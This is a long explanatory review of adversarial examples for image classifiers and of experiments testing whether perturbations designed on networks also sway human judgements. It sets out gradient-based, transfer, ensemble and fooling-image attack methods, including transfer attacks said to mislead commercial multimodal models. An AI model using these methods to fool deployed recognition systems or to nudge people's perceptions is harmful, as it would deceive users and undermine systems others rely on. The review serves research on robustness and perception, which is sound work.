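# Whether People, Animals and Machines Are Fooled by the Same Adversarial Inputs

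## What an adversarial example is and what sharing one would mean

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a recognition system give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are photographs. An attacker very slightly changes the pixels in a picture of a bear that a neural network classifies correctly, and the network now classifies it as a truck. Most people still see a bear in the altered picture, and if they notice the change, they take it for noise. Researchers first demonstrated this in deep networks in 2013, and many have since treated it as a basic difference between machine vision and human vision. Experiments on people, monkeys and other animals have complicated that view, but how much depends on what it would mean for two systems to share the weakness.

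### Attacking one classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The list has 1,000 classes for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to train many classifiers. Given a photograph of bananas, a good classifier puts nearly all the probability on "banana". Raising the red value of one pixel a little changes the probabilities by a minute amount. Calculus gives the gradient, which is the direction and steepness of that change for every pixel value at once. An attacker who wants the answer "crocodile" moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the probability of "crocodile", recomputes the gradient on the altered picture, and repeats.

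Left to run, this could turn the bananas into a picture of something else entirely. So the attacker fixes a perturbation budget, ε, and after each step pulls back any change that has gone over it. Write $x$ for the original picture, $y$ for its correct class, $\delta$ for the perturbation (the change added to the pixel values) and $p(c \mid x)$ for the probability of class $c$. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, so the attacker drives down the probability of the right one:

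$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; -\log p(y \mid x+\delta)$$

In a targeted attack the attacker picks one wrong answer $t$ in advance and drives its probability up:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; -\log p(t \mid x+\delta)$$

The bananas come from Wichmann and Geirhos's *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023). The attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier, then classified the bananas as baseball, power drill or African crocodile, depending on which label the attack targeted.

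Computing the gradient requires the network's internal details, and an attack that uses them is a white-box attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker can only observe the network's outputs. Such an attacker can design the adversarial example on a different network, whose details they do have, and hope that it also works on the target. An example that does is said to transfer. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks with different architectures or different training data, and sometimes to programs that are not neural networks. An image that fools five networks at once is more likely to fool an arbitrary sixth, according to earlier work described in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). Transfer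 still works on current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled leading commercial models with images that they had altered using only public models.

People are black boxes because nobody can compute a brain's gradients, and their answers also vary from one trial to the next and depend on what they saw before. Experimenters therefore design the picture using a neural network and then show it to people, which makes the experiment a transfer attack.

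### Training a network against attack

The most widely studied defence is to train a network on adversarial examples of itself. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$, the millions of numbers that fix how the network responds, until the average error on the training pictures is small. Adversarial training does the same with the worst version of each picture that the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} -\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x+\delta) \Big]$$

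In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) set up the same objective for models that handle pictures and text together, and they describe the inner maximisation as a simulated white-box attacker. Nobody can solve that inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with a few gradient steps. The four robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared with people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were trained with three. A network trained this way is called adversarially trained, or robust. Small perturbations change its answers less than they change a standard network's, but the training guarantees nothing about perturbations larger than its budget.

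It also somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with conventionally trained networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones averaged 8.5 percentage points lower accuracy on unattacked pictures.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached the highest published accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures, 71.54%, in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. That is only half a point above the 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). Malik and colleagues found that the accuracy of standard models that combine pictures with text falls to near zero under white-box attack.

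Any such figure reflects only the attacks that someone has tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists a network called MeanSparse as 75.28% accurate under the usual set of attacks, but 73.10% accurate under an attack better suited to it. This caution applies even more to people, because nobody can run a white-box attack on them, so a failure to fool them may reflect a poor attack.

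### How large a perturbation is

Experimenters state budgets in two main ways, and the numbers look nothing alike. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change made to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all the values:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so it has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Dividing an L2 norm by the square root of that number, about 388, gives the root-mean-square change per value, a kind of average. With values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 30 allows a root-mean-square change of 30/388 = 0.077 per value. That is about 20 levels on the scale of 0 to 255 that image files usually use. An L2 budget of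 3 allows about 2 levels. An L∞ budget of 32 levels allows each value to change by up to 32/255 = 0.125. If every value changes by that much, the L2 norm is 0.125 × 388, or about 49.

| Budget for a 224 by 224 colour picture | Largest root-mean-square change, in levels | Largest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| L2 of 3 | 2.0 | 3 |
| L∞ of 4 levels | 4 | 6.1 |
| L∞ of 16 levels | 16 | 24.3 |
| L2 of 30 | 19.7 | 30 |
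| L∞ of 32 levels | 32 | 48.7 |

The conversion is rough because the two norms permit different changes. An L2 budget of 30 lets an attacker turn 300 black pixels white, enough for an obvious patch about 17 pixels square. An L∞ budget of 32 levels rules out that patch but allows a faint pattern over the whole picture. L2 figures also depend on picture size. On CIFAR-10, where a picture has only 3,072 values, an L2 budget of 0.5 amounts to 2.3 levels per value. The equivalent L2 budget on a 224 by 224 picture would be about 3.5.

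### What counts as a mistake

Elsayed and colleagues use an earlier definition of an adversarial example as an input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". They point out that people often read two further conditions into it, that the change must be imperceptible and that a mistake means a departure from human judgement. Either condition would rule out adversarial examples for people before anyone ran an experiment. A person whose answer goes from "cat" to "dog" has perceived a change, so an imperceptible change could never produce that switch. And if the right answer is defined as whatever people say, people are never wrong. The definition in Wiyatno and colleagues' review, which is about machines, leans this way, since it requires the input to cause a mistake "despite resembling a valid input to a human".

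Some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, have a correct answer that doesn't depend on human judgment. It is not obvious what the true class of an altered photograph would be, because the photograph no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues keep the label that people gave the original picture and assume that the perturbation is too small to change it. They limited the size of the perturbation so that a viewer with unlimited time would still name the original class. A hurried viewer who gives a different answer has therefore made a mistake, judged by what an unhurried viewer would say.

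This works as long as unhurried viewers still name the original class, which they may not at larger budgets or on small pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), an attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a budget of 8 levels fooled a leading robust network on 2,629 of them. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then classified those 2,629. The study set aside 727 as invalid and estimated average human accuracy over the whole attacked set at about 90%. The error rate alone doesn't show whether the attack fooled people on some of these pictures or turned them into pictures of something else.

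Wichmann and Geirhos use a stricter standard. They would call people vulnerable in the way standard networks are only if a tiny perturbation to an arbitrary picture could make a person give any class the attacker chose. They don't count hard pictures, ambiguous pictures or visual illusions, and they doubt that people have any adversarial examples in this sense. Their standard fairly describes what happens to ResNet-50 with the bananas, but it excludes a weaker effect, in which a perturbation makes one particular wrong answer somewhat more likely. That is the sort of effect one would look for first in people. The looser definition includes it, provided that every result is reported with its budget. Without a limit on the budget, the claim is trivial, because an attacker could replace the bananas with a crocodile.

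### Three claims about sharing

"People and networks are fooled alike" can mean that some inputs fool each of them, though not necessarily the same ones. It can also mean that the same inputs fool both, which is called transfer. A third meaning is matched sensitivity, which means that perturbations of the same size disturb both to a similar degree, whether or not the same perturbations do so. Equal accuracy on ordinary pictures implies none of these.

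Suppose a picture is described by two numbers, one for shape and one for texture. Ordinary cats have shape +1 and texture +0.1, and ordinary dogs have shape −1 and texture −0.1. The shape classifier labels a picture "cat" when the shape number is positive, and the texture classifier does so when the texture number is positive. Both are right every time. Now allow an L∞ budget of 0.2. Lowering a cat's texture from +0.1 to −0.1 changes the texture classifier's label to "dog" but doesn't affect the shape classifier. Changing the shape classifier's label would take a change in shape of at least 1, five times the budget. The two classifiers have the same perfect accuracy on ordinary pictures but very different sensitivities. Within this budget, only the texture classifier has adversarial examples, and they don't transfer to the shape classifier.

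The claims also come apart from one another. Let texture be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and raise the budget to 1.1. Now an attacker can fool either classifier, with the same size of change, but the smallest change that fools one does nothing to the other. That is matched sensitivity without transfer. For the reverse, take two classifiers that both go by shape, one answering "cat" above 0 and the other only above 0.5. Any cat pushed below 0 fools both, yet the stricter classifier gives way after half the change. (With dogs it is the other way round.)

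Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, draw much the same distinctions. They cite a theoretical argument that any classifier that makes some errors on noisy inputs, including a person, will have adversarial examples, and add that the ones that fool people need not be the ones that fool networks. They take it as well known that a perturbation that dominates a network's answer has far less influence on a person's, and ask only whether it pushes both in the same direction. If it did, that would be evidence of transfer, but people would still be much less sensitive to the perturbation than networks. Transfer also doesn't mean that two systems classify pictures the same way, since, as Reznik and colleagues observe, partial correspondence is enough to produce it. In the toy world, a classifier that added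 the shape and texture numbers together would be fooled by some of the attacks on the shape classifier and still disagree with it about many odd pictures.

### The primate visual pathway

There is a biological reason to expect some transfer. In people and other primates, signals from the retina pass through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex, where many neurons respond to edges at particular places and angles. The signals then pass through several more areas to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway for recognising objects, where neurons respond to more complex things such as faces. Many image classifiers have a loosely similar layout, with early layers that pick up local detail and later ones that combine it. The resemblance goes beyond layout. Wichmann and Geirhos recount an influential study in which the networks that recognised objects better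 also predicted the firing of macaque IT neurons better.

There are also large differences between the human visual system and the classifiers. The eye has high resolution only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, so a fine perturbation near the edge of a picture may never reach the cortex. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than forward ones, whereas signals in most of the classifiers in these experiments run only from pixels to answer. People also move their eyes around a scene. To reduce these differences, experimenters often show a picture for a fraction of a second and immediately follow it with a patterned mask, which limits the time for feedback and leaves mostly the fast first pass of visual processing. A perturbation that works only under those conditions fools that first pass, but may have no effect on a person who can keep looking.

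## Small perturbations designed on standard networks and shown to people

Elsayed and colleagues designed their 2018 experiment to test that first pass. People who see a clean photograph for a fraction of a second already make some mistakes, so even a perturbation with a weak effect should change their error rate measurably. With unlimited time, they get nearly every picture right, and a weak effect would not show up in their answers.

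### An attack on ten networks at once

The photographs came from three pairs of ImageNet classes: cats and dogs (the "pets" group), spiders and snakes ("hazard"), and broccoli and cabbage ("vegetables"). Each perturbation targeted the other class in the pair, so a photograph of a cat received a perturbation towards "dog". ImageNet's own classes, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", are too narrow for most people to name, so the experimenters added up a network's probabilities for all the dog breeds to get one probability for "dog", and did the same for the other five classes.

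To improve the odds of transfer to people, they attacked ten networks together. Writing $p_k(c \mid x)$ for the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, they combined the ten by averaging logarithms:

$$p_{\text{ens}}(c \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log p_k(c \mid x)\Big)$$

The attack on this combined probability changed pixel values in steps of 2 levels and kept each pixel within 32 levels of its original value (an L∞ limit). Elsayed and colleagues kept an adversarial image only if it fooled all ten networks.

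They also put a blurring layer in front of the networks to imitate the retina. The picture covered 14.2 degrees of the visual field, nearly three times the width of the region the eye sees sharply. The layer blurred each part of the picture according to its distance from the centre, using measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. Without it, some of the allowed change to the picture could have been wasted on fine detail near the edges, where people see less sharply.

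Before showing the pictures to people, the experimenters tested them on two networks that had not been used to create the attack, one standard and one adversarially trained. The attacks succeeded on 57% to 89% of the pictures, depending on the network and the group.

### The task and its controls

Thirty-eight people took part, each completing between 140 and 950 trials. A cross appeared at the centre of the screen for half a second to a second, and then the picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, each lasting 20 milliseconds. The participant had a little over two seconds to make a forced choice by pressing one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

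A perturbation of 32 levels is easy to see, and people might make more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on clean ones simply because any noise that strong makes a picture harder to read. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. This kept the size and texture of the pixel changes, but they no longer lined up with the cat's ears or outline. The flipped perturbations changed the two unseen networks' answers on at most 1.5% of pictures. If people make more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, the strength of the noise alone cannot explain the difference.

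In the other control, the "false" condition, neither available answer was correct, so lower picture quality could not make participants less accurate. For example, a participant sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane perturbed towards either "dog" or "cat". If the perturbation has no effect, people should press the targeted button half the time. The budget here was slightly larger, at 40 levels.

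### What people did

In all three groups, people in the false condition chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time. This bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for vegetables.

When the right answer was available, people made more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who published the same data again as the first experiment of their 2023 paper, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval). Most participants showed the effect, though by no means all:

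| Group | Participants | Less accurate on adversarial than on clean pictures | Less accurate on adversarial than on flipped pictures | Attack success on the unseen standard and robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 | 87%, 89% |
| Hazard | 24 | 19 | 16 | 85%, 87% |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 | 57%, 74% |

The flipped column is the better test because the comparison with clean pictures includes any harm done by plain noise. Its count for pets is not far from an even split, since a fair coin gives 22 or more heads in 35 tosses about one time in eleven. Pooling all the trials gives stronger evidence. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one seen less than once in a thousand experiments for pets and for vegetables, and about once in twenty for the hazard group. The hazard group had the strongest lean in the false condition but the weakest evidence in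 the flipped comparison, so it is hard to say which classes are easiest to confuse people about.

In the false condition, the lean towards the targeted class was significant among people's quicker answers but not among their slowest. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly when they were more confident. The perturbation could also affect the first pass of visual processing, with its effect weakening as slower processing follows. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

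An anonymous reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper objected that people might have given the targeted answer just because cats and dogs look alike at a glance. That would explain a high error rate, but not why errors were more common with the perturbation upright than upside down, since both versions used the same cats and dogs. It also doesn't explain why an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" drew more "dog" answers than one with a perturbation towards "cat". The reviewer's other objection, that people generally look at the world without a time limit, is harder to dismiss.

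### Longer viewing

Elsayed and colleagues claimed to have fooled only people who saw the images briefly. In slides presented in September 2018, they describe one picture of a spider perturbed towards "snake". Four of the six people who saw it briefly answered "snake", but none of the 13 who later looked at it for as long as they liked did. They conclude that transfer "mostly vanishes" with long viewing.

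The paper offered two possible explanations for this. People with more time may really be harder to fool, because feedback within the visual cortex corrects the first impression. Or they may be just as easy to fool with some other perturbation, which nobody can find by attacking networks without feedback.

Both readings depend on the effect going away. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by giving 50 people unlimited time on the cat and dog pictures from 2018. These participants still made more errors on the adversarial pictures (13.5%) than on the flipped ones (8.9%). The 4.6-point gap is at the low end of the range for the brief display, although the two results come from different people and the brief-display result also covers spiders, snakes and vegetables. So "mostly vanishes" looks too strong at 32 levels.

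The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because flipping a perturbation preserves its strength but not its position on the picture. An attack on a dog picture may put its largest changes on the dog's muzzle, where the evidence for "dog" is. Flipped upside down, the same changes may fall on the carpet. A person who can't make out the muzzle may press "cat" without seeing anything cat-like, since it is the only other button. More time wouldn't help, because the detail is no longer there to see. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that such obscured detail may account for part of the 2018 effect. It cannot easily account for the false condition, because the picture there showed an aeroplane and had no muzzle to obscure.

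Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, varied the viewing time from 17 to 800 milliseconds. Their perturbations had an L2 budget of 20, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 13 levels. The perturbations disrupted people's answers at a largely stable rate over that range of times, with at most a modest increase at the shortest ones. Some of the perturbations came from a standard network, but the rest came from robust networks, whose perturbations affect people much more strongly. The study is therefore better evidence about attacks designed on robust networks than about the attacks in this section.

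### Two versions of one picture

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues tried to detect a weak influence without using a brief display, a mask or a large perturbation. People asked to name a picture of an omelette will say "omelette" even if a faint pattern has been added to it. So the experimenters showed two altered versions of the same omelette picture side by side, left them on the screen until the participant answered, and asked which looked more like a cat. Since both versions show the same omelette, people should choose each equally often if the perturbations have no influence.

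The perturbations came from an attack on six networks, with L∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Because participants used their own computers and sat at different distances and angles, the attack randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the picture at every step so that the perturbation would survive such changes. The attack also kept the retinal blurring layer, but the experimenters could not detect that it reliably increased the effect on people. Each participant answered 96 scored questions and eight with obvious answers, and the experimenters discarded the data of people who failed the obvious ones.

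Three experiments used this method with different pairs:

| Experiment | The two versions | People | Lean towards the networks' answer, in points above 50% (95% interval, all budgets together) | What else might cause a lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 | One version may simply be sharper |
| 3 | An omelette with a perturbation towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 | One version may look more distorted |
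| 4 | An omelette with a perturbation towards "cat", and the same omelette with one towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 | People may interpret the odd question in different ways |

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural one, since one picture of a cat can sensibly look more cat-like than another. But an attack might make a picture more cat-like to a network just by sharpening it, and people might prefer the sharper picture. Experiment 3 controls for this by using the same perturbation in both versions, mirrored in one, so that the changes are exactly the same size and kind. A check found that the unmirrored versions still looked more distorted, but a further test indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

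The design of Experiment 4 rules out both concerns. Blocks of trials alternated between two questions about the same kind of pair, "which is more cat-like?" and "which is more truck-like?" Someone who always picked the sharper picture, or the more distorted one, would match the networks on one question but not the other, and score 50% overall. A person can score higher only if their choice depends on the question.

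One drawback of asking people which image is more "cat-like" is that the question is strange. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. If people interpret "cat-like" in different ways, that mostly adds noise and pulls the score towards 50%, so it can hide an effect more easily than create one. The instructions are more of a concern, because they told participants their answers would be compared with a machine's. Some may have looked for what a machine might pick up on, at least where they could see the perturbation.

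In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered by an attack. People did poorly when the budget was 1 or 2 levels. They noticed the alteration more than half the time at 4 levels and more than 80% of the time at 8. So nearly everyone could probably see the alteration in the 16-level pictures from Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, and the 2-level pictures are the best test of a perturbation that people would overlook.

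### Fifty-two per cent

People leaned toward the targeted answer at a budget of 2 levels in all three experiments, and the lean grew with the budget. In Experiment 4, they chose the targeted answer on 52% of trials at 2 levels. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about the results, co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein said the lean at that budget was 2 to 3%. The average over all four budgets in Experiment 4 was about 56%, so the average at 4, 8 and 16 levels must have been about 57%.

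Veerabadran and colleagues tested the same 2-level pairs on a network that had not been used to make the perturbations, and it favoured the targeted answer on 85.3% of them. The comparison with people is fair in one respect, because the perturbations were not designed on people either and had to transfer in both cases.

A simple model makes the two percentages easier to compare. Suppose the perturbation settles the choice on some fraction $q$ of trials and the rest are coin tosses. The targeted answer then comes up with probability

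$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2}$$

This gives $q$ = 4% for 52% and about 71% for 85.3%. Inattention explains little of the gap. If people had ignored the pictures on a tenth of the trials, their score on the other trials would still have been only 52.2%.

An effect this small can still be statistically reliable because so many people took part. If the 96 questions were evenly divided among the four budgets, each person saw 24 pairs at the 2-level budget, and a 52% score is about half an answer more than chance. One person guessing on 24 pairs would typically score about 10 points away from 50%, far more than the 2-point effect. The average for 389 people guessing would typically be only about half a point away, a quarter of the effect. All four conditions in each of the three experiments showed a reliable effect, so the evidence doesn't depend on one class. A few odd pictures don't seem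 to drive the result either, since pairs that swayed an unseen network more also tended to sway people more, though the correlations were weak (0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments).

People still made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels, when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them single adversarial pictures and asked what was in them. By Wichmann and Geirhos's standard, which requires the attacker to be able to impose any class, the experiments did not fool people. They do show transfer in the weaker sense that a perturbation nudges people in the direction it was designed to push networks. The 2024 study *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes perturbations from standard networks as fooling people only when time is short, which is roughly right if fooling someone means changing the name they give to the picture.

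Both papers raise the possibility that someone could alter a photograph of a politician to make them seem more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues argue that an effect too weak to matter for any individual could still be reliable across a population. That is true of averages, but their participants compared two nearly identical pictures with no other information, while a voter looking at a single photograph of a politician usually has plenty. None of the experiments tested whether a perturbation can shift a judgement like trust.

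### Attention-based and convolutional networks

The networks in the 2018 attack were all convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the picture. Their early layers therefore respond only to local detail, much like neurons in the primary visual cortex. An attention-based network cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch influence every other from the start. This design came from language processing, not from the visual system. If perturbations transfer to people because convolutional networks are built somewhat like the visual cortex, perturbations from attention-based networks should transfer less well.

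Veerabadran and colleagues trained a convolutional model and an attention-based one on the same pictures, to almost the same ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%). They first ran a version of Experiment 4 with perturbations from each. People chose the targeted answer on 51.5% of trials with the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with the attention-based ones. Both figures are reliably above 50%, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

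Experiment 5 compared the two models directly. Each of 396 people saw two versions of the same picture, both with a 16-level perturbation towards the same class, one designed on the convolutional model and the other on the attention-based model. They chose the attention-based version as more cat-like (or dog-like, bird-like or bottle-like) more often, by 10 to 13 percentage points.

The experimenters traced this preference to edges. They smoothed each perturbation while keeping its sharp boundaries, then ran a standard edge detector and counted the edge segments. The attention-based perturbations contained more edges, which tended to follow the outlines of the original object. People were also slightly more likely to choose whichever perturbation in a pair had more edges (a correlation of 0.16). The attention-based model also relied somewhat more on shape. On pictures that combine one object's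 shape with another's texture, it classified by shape 46.9% of the time, against 41.7% for the convolutional model. People rely mainly on shape, so Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that attention-based networks represent pictures more as people do.

A simpler explanation is that people may have preferred the picture with more visible structure, and so picked the attention-based version whatever the question was. Experiment 5 lacks Experiment 4's safeguard against this, because both versions target the same class and no opposite question cancels a general preference. The experimenters ruled out differences in brightness and contrast, but they did find a difference in edges. In the comparison that has the safeguard, the attention-based advantage was one percentage point and statistically doubtful. Reznik and colleagues, using a different task and robust networks, found a weak match with people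 for their two convolutional networks but not for their two attention-based ones. The evidence that attention-based networks respond to images more as people do is therefore weak.

That both kinds of network influence people at all is better established, and it matters more for the explanation.

### Why a network's perturbation should affect a person

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that networks' resemblance to the anatomy of the visual cortex cannot be the main reason the perturbations influence people, since perturbations designed on networks without that resemblance work at least as well. Both kinds of network were trained on photographs, and the researchers propose that networks and people have become sensitive to the same higher-order statistics of natural images.

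The simplest statistics of a picture are its average brightness and its contrast. Others relate pairs of pixels, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar colours. Higher-order statistics involve many pixels together. A contour, for example, is a long run of small brightness changes that line up. If certain faint alignments are slightly more common in pictures of cats than in other pictures, a network trained to classify every photograph correctly will use them, and a visual system with years of experience of cats may have learned them too. A perturbation towards "cat" adds such alignments to a picture of an omelette. The network's answer then depends largely on them, while a person judges by the omelette and registers the alignments faintly, if at all.

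This fits the results, and the edge analysis gives it some support, but the experimenters reached it mostly by ruling out the alternative. None of them chose a particular statistic, added it to a picture without using a network, and tested whether people responded to it. The 2018 paper reports only informal observations that its perturbations seemed to break up or strengthen edges, alter textures, and exploit dark regions, where a small change in pixel values is easier to see.

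Veerabadran and colleagues list several likely causes of the gap between 52% and 85.3%: people learn from far richer experience than a set of photographs, use their vision for much more than naming objects, perceive scenes as objects in three dimensions, and have feedback connections that the networks lack. Much of a perturbation may also exploit quirks of the particular networks it was designed on. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, looked for such quirks in networks that researchers use to predict brain activity. They fitted 14 standard networks to brain scans of four people looking at photographs, concentrating on areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The networks predicted the scans about equally well, but perturbations with an L2 budget of 5, too small for people to notice in a pilot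 test, could drastically change a standard network's predicted response. Perturbations designed on one standard network did not carry over to others, although perturbations from robust networks did.

If standard networks share so little with one another, a perturbation designed on just one of them probably contains little that a brain would respond to. That would help explain why Elsayed and colleagues thought it important to attack many networks together, which favours whatever the networks have in common. But McNeal and Ratan Murty used predicted brain responses and did not scan anyone looking at a perturbed picture. Their transfer test also used a single gradient step, a much weaker attack than those in the experiments on people.

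There seems to be no published direct replication of Experiments 2 to 4. The 2018 and 2023 papers come from overlapping teams, mostly at Google. The participants' answers are public, so anyone can check the analysis, but confirming the effect would require new participants. If the lean at 2 levels is as large as Veerabadran and colleagues measured, an independent team would need about 240 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, by the usual sample-size formula.

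## Whether people can tell what a machine will see

The experiments described so far measured whether a perturbation shifted people's own answers. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess what answer a machine had given. A person can guess correctly without being fooled by the picture, and much of the argument over the study's results is about what a correct guess means.

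### Pictures of nothing

Most of the argument concerns fooling images, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced in 2015. They started from meaningless pictures, made random changes, and kept those that raised the probability a network gave to a chosen class. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, confidently labelled the resulting abstract patterns as bagels or pinwheels. They encoded the images in two ways. In direct encoding, each pixel value mutates separately, and the result looks like television static. In indirect encoding, the mutations act on a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns such as the crossing red lines that AlexNet labelled "baseball".

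A fooling image is an adversarial example that has no original photograph, so it has no perturbation budget. None of the network's labels is correct for it. The definitions in *Fooling Examples* (2023) allow people to answer "unrecognizable", which is not an option for the classifier.

Newer networks have the same weakness. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2015 work with more attempts per class. With static alone, median confidence in the chosen class reached 99.9% on AlexNet, 79.5% on ResNet-50 and 99.5% on ViT-B/16, an attention-based network. They then tried a cruder attack. It starts from a black picture, repeatedly changes one colour value of one random pixel, and keeps each change that raises the probability of the chosen class. After 50,000 tries per class, only about 1% to 4% of the pixels had changed, and median confidence was at least 96.8% on all three networks.

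### Guessing the label

Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had labelled each picture and that its labels were sometimes surprising, then asked them to guess the label. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, using five sets of adversarial images that other researchers had designed purely to fool networks.

In the simplest version, a participant saw a fooling image with two labels, the machine's and one drawn at random from those of the other images in the set. Someone who picks "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob may only be matching colours, so another experiment offered the machine's first and second choices, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". Two more experiments offered all 48 labels at once, and one of these did not mention the machine in its instructions but asked "What is this?"

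The remaining experiments used other kinds of images. For the static images, participants saw a label with five real photographs of the class and picked the best match from eight patches of static. For altered handwritten digits, they chose among the nine digits other than the original. The last two sets were photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner and computer-drawn objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a network classified as a power drill.

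Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people, and how many images, showed above-chance agreement with the machine. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the average agreement from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Experiment | Images | Choice | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
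| 1 | 48 patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74% (50%) |
| 2 | Same | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 62% (50%) |
| 3a | Same | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 79% | 10% (2%) |
| 3b | Same | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10% (2%) |
| 4 | 8 patches of static | Pick the patch that fits the label | 81% | 100% | 29% (12.5%) |
| 5 | 100 altered digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 73% | 16% (11%) |
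| 6 | 22 photographs with a noisy corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% | 73% (50%) |
| 7 | 106 altered 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% | 60% (50%) |

Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to machine errors than researchers had assumed, and that people and networks must share some of the features they use to label images. They also conjectured that people will tend to find that adversarial noise resembles its target class if the noise is visible, works across networks, and fools a system with human-level accuracy. They called this conjecture "knowable noise".

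They did not expect this to cover the faintest perturbations. In a famous example, a network classifies a very slightly altered panda as a gibbon, and they doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in it even in a forced choice. They put this down to the limits of eyes and screens, since some perturbations of this kind are too small to change any pixel value on a monitor. (The later experiments with paired pictures did find a slight lean even at a budget of 2 levels.)

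### Ninety per cent or ten

The table gives two very different impressions of Experiment 3a, in which 88% of people agreed with the machine more than chance would predict and yet average agreement was 10%. Both figures are correct. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone choosing at random matches the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted a participant as above chance for two or more matches, and also counted half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a group of blindfolded participants would score. The probability of $k$ matches is

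$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\tfrac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

which gives about 0.26 for two or more matches and 0.37 for exactly one. The blindfolded group would therefore score 0.26 + 0.37/2, or about 45%. The real 88% is well above that, so the agreement was widespread. But it was also weak. The average participant matched the machine on fewer than five of the 48 images, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of them.

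Zhou and Firestone chose their measure because raw accuracy depends on attention and motivation. It does, but inattention can hardly explain 43 misses out of 48.

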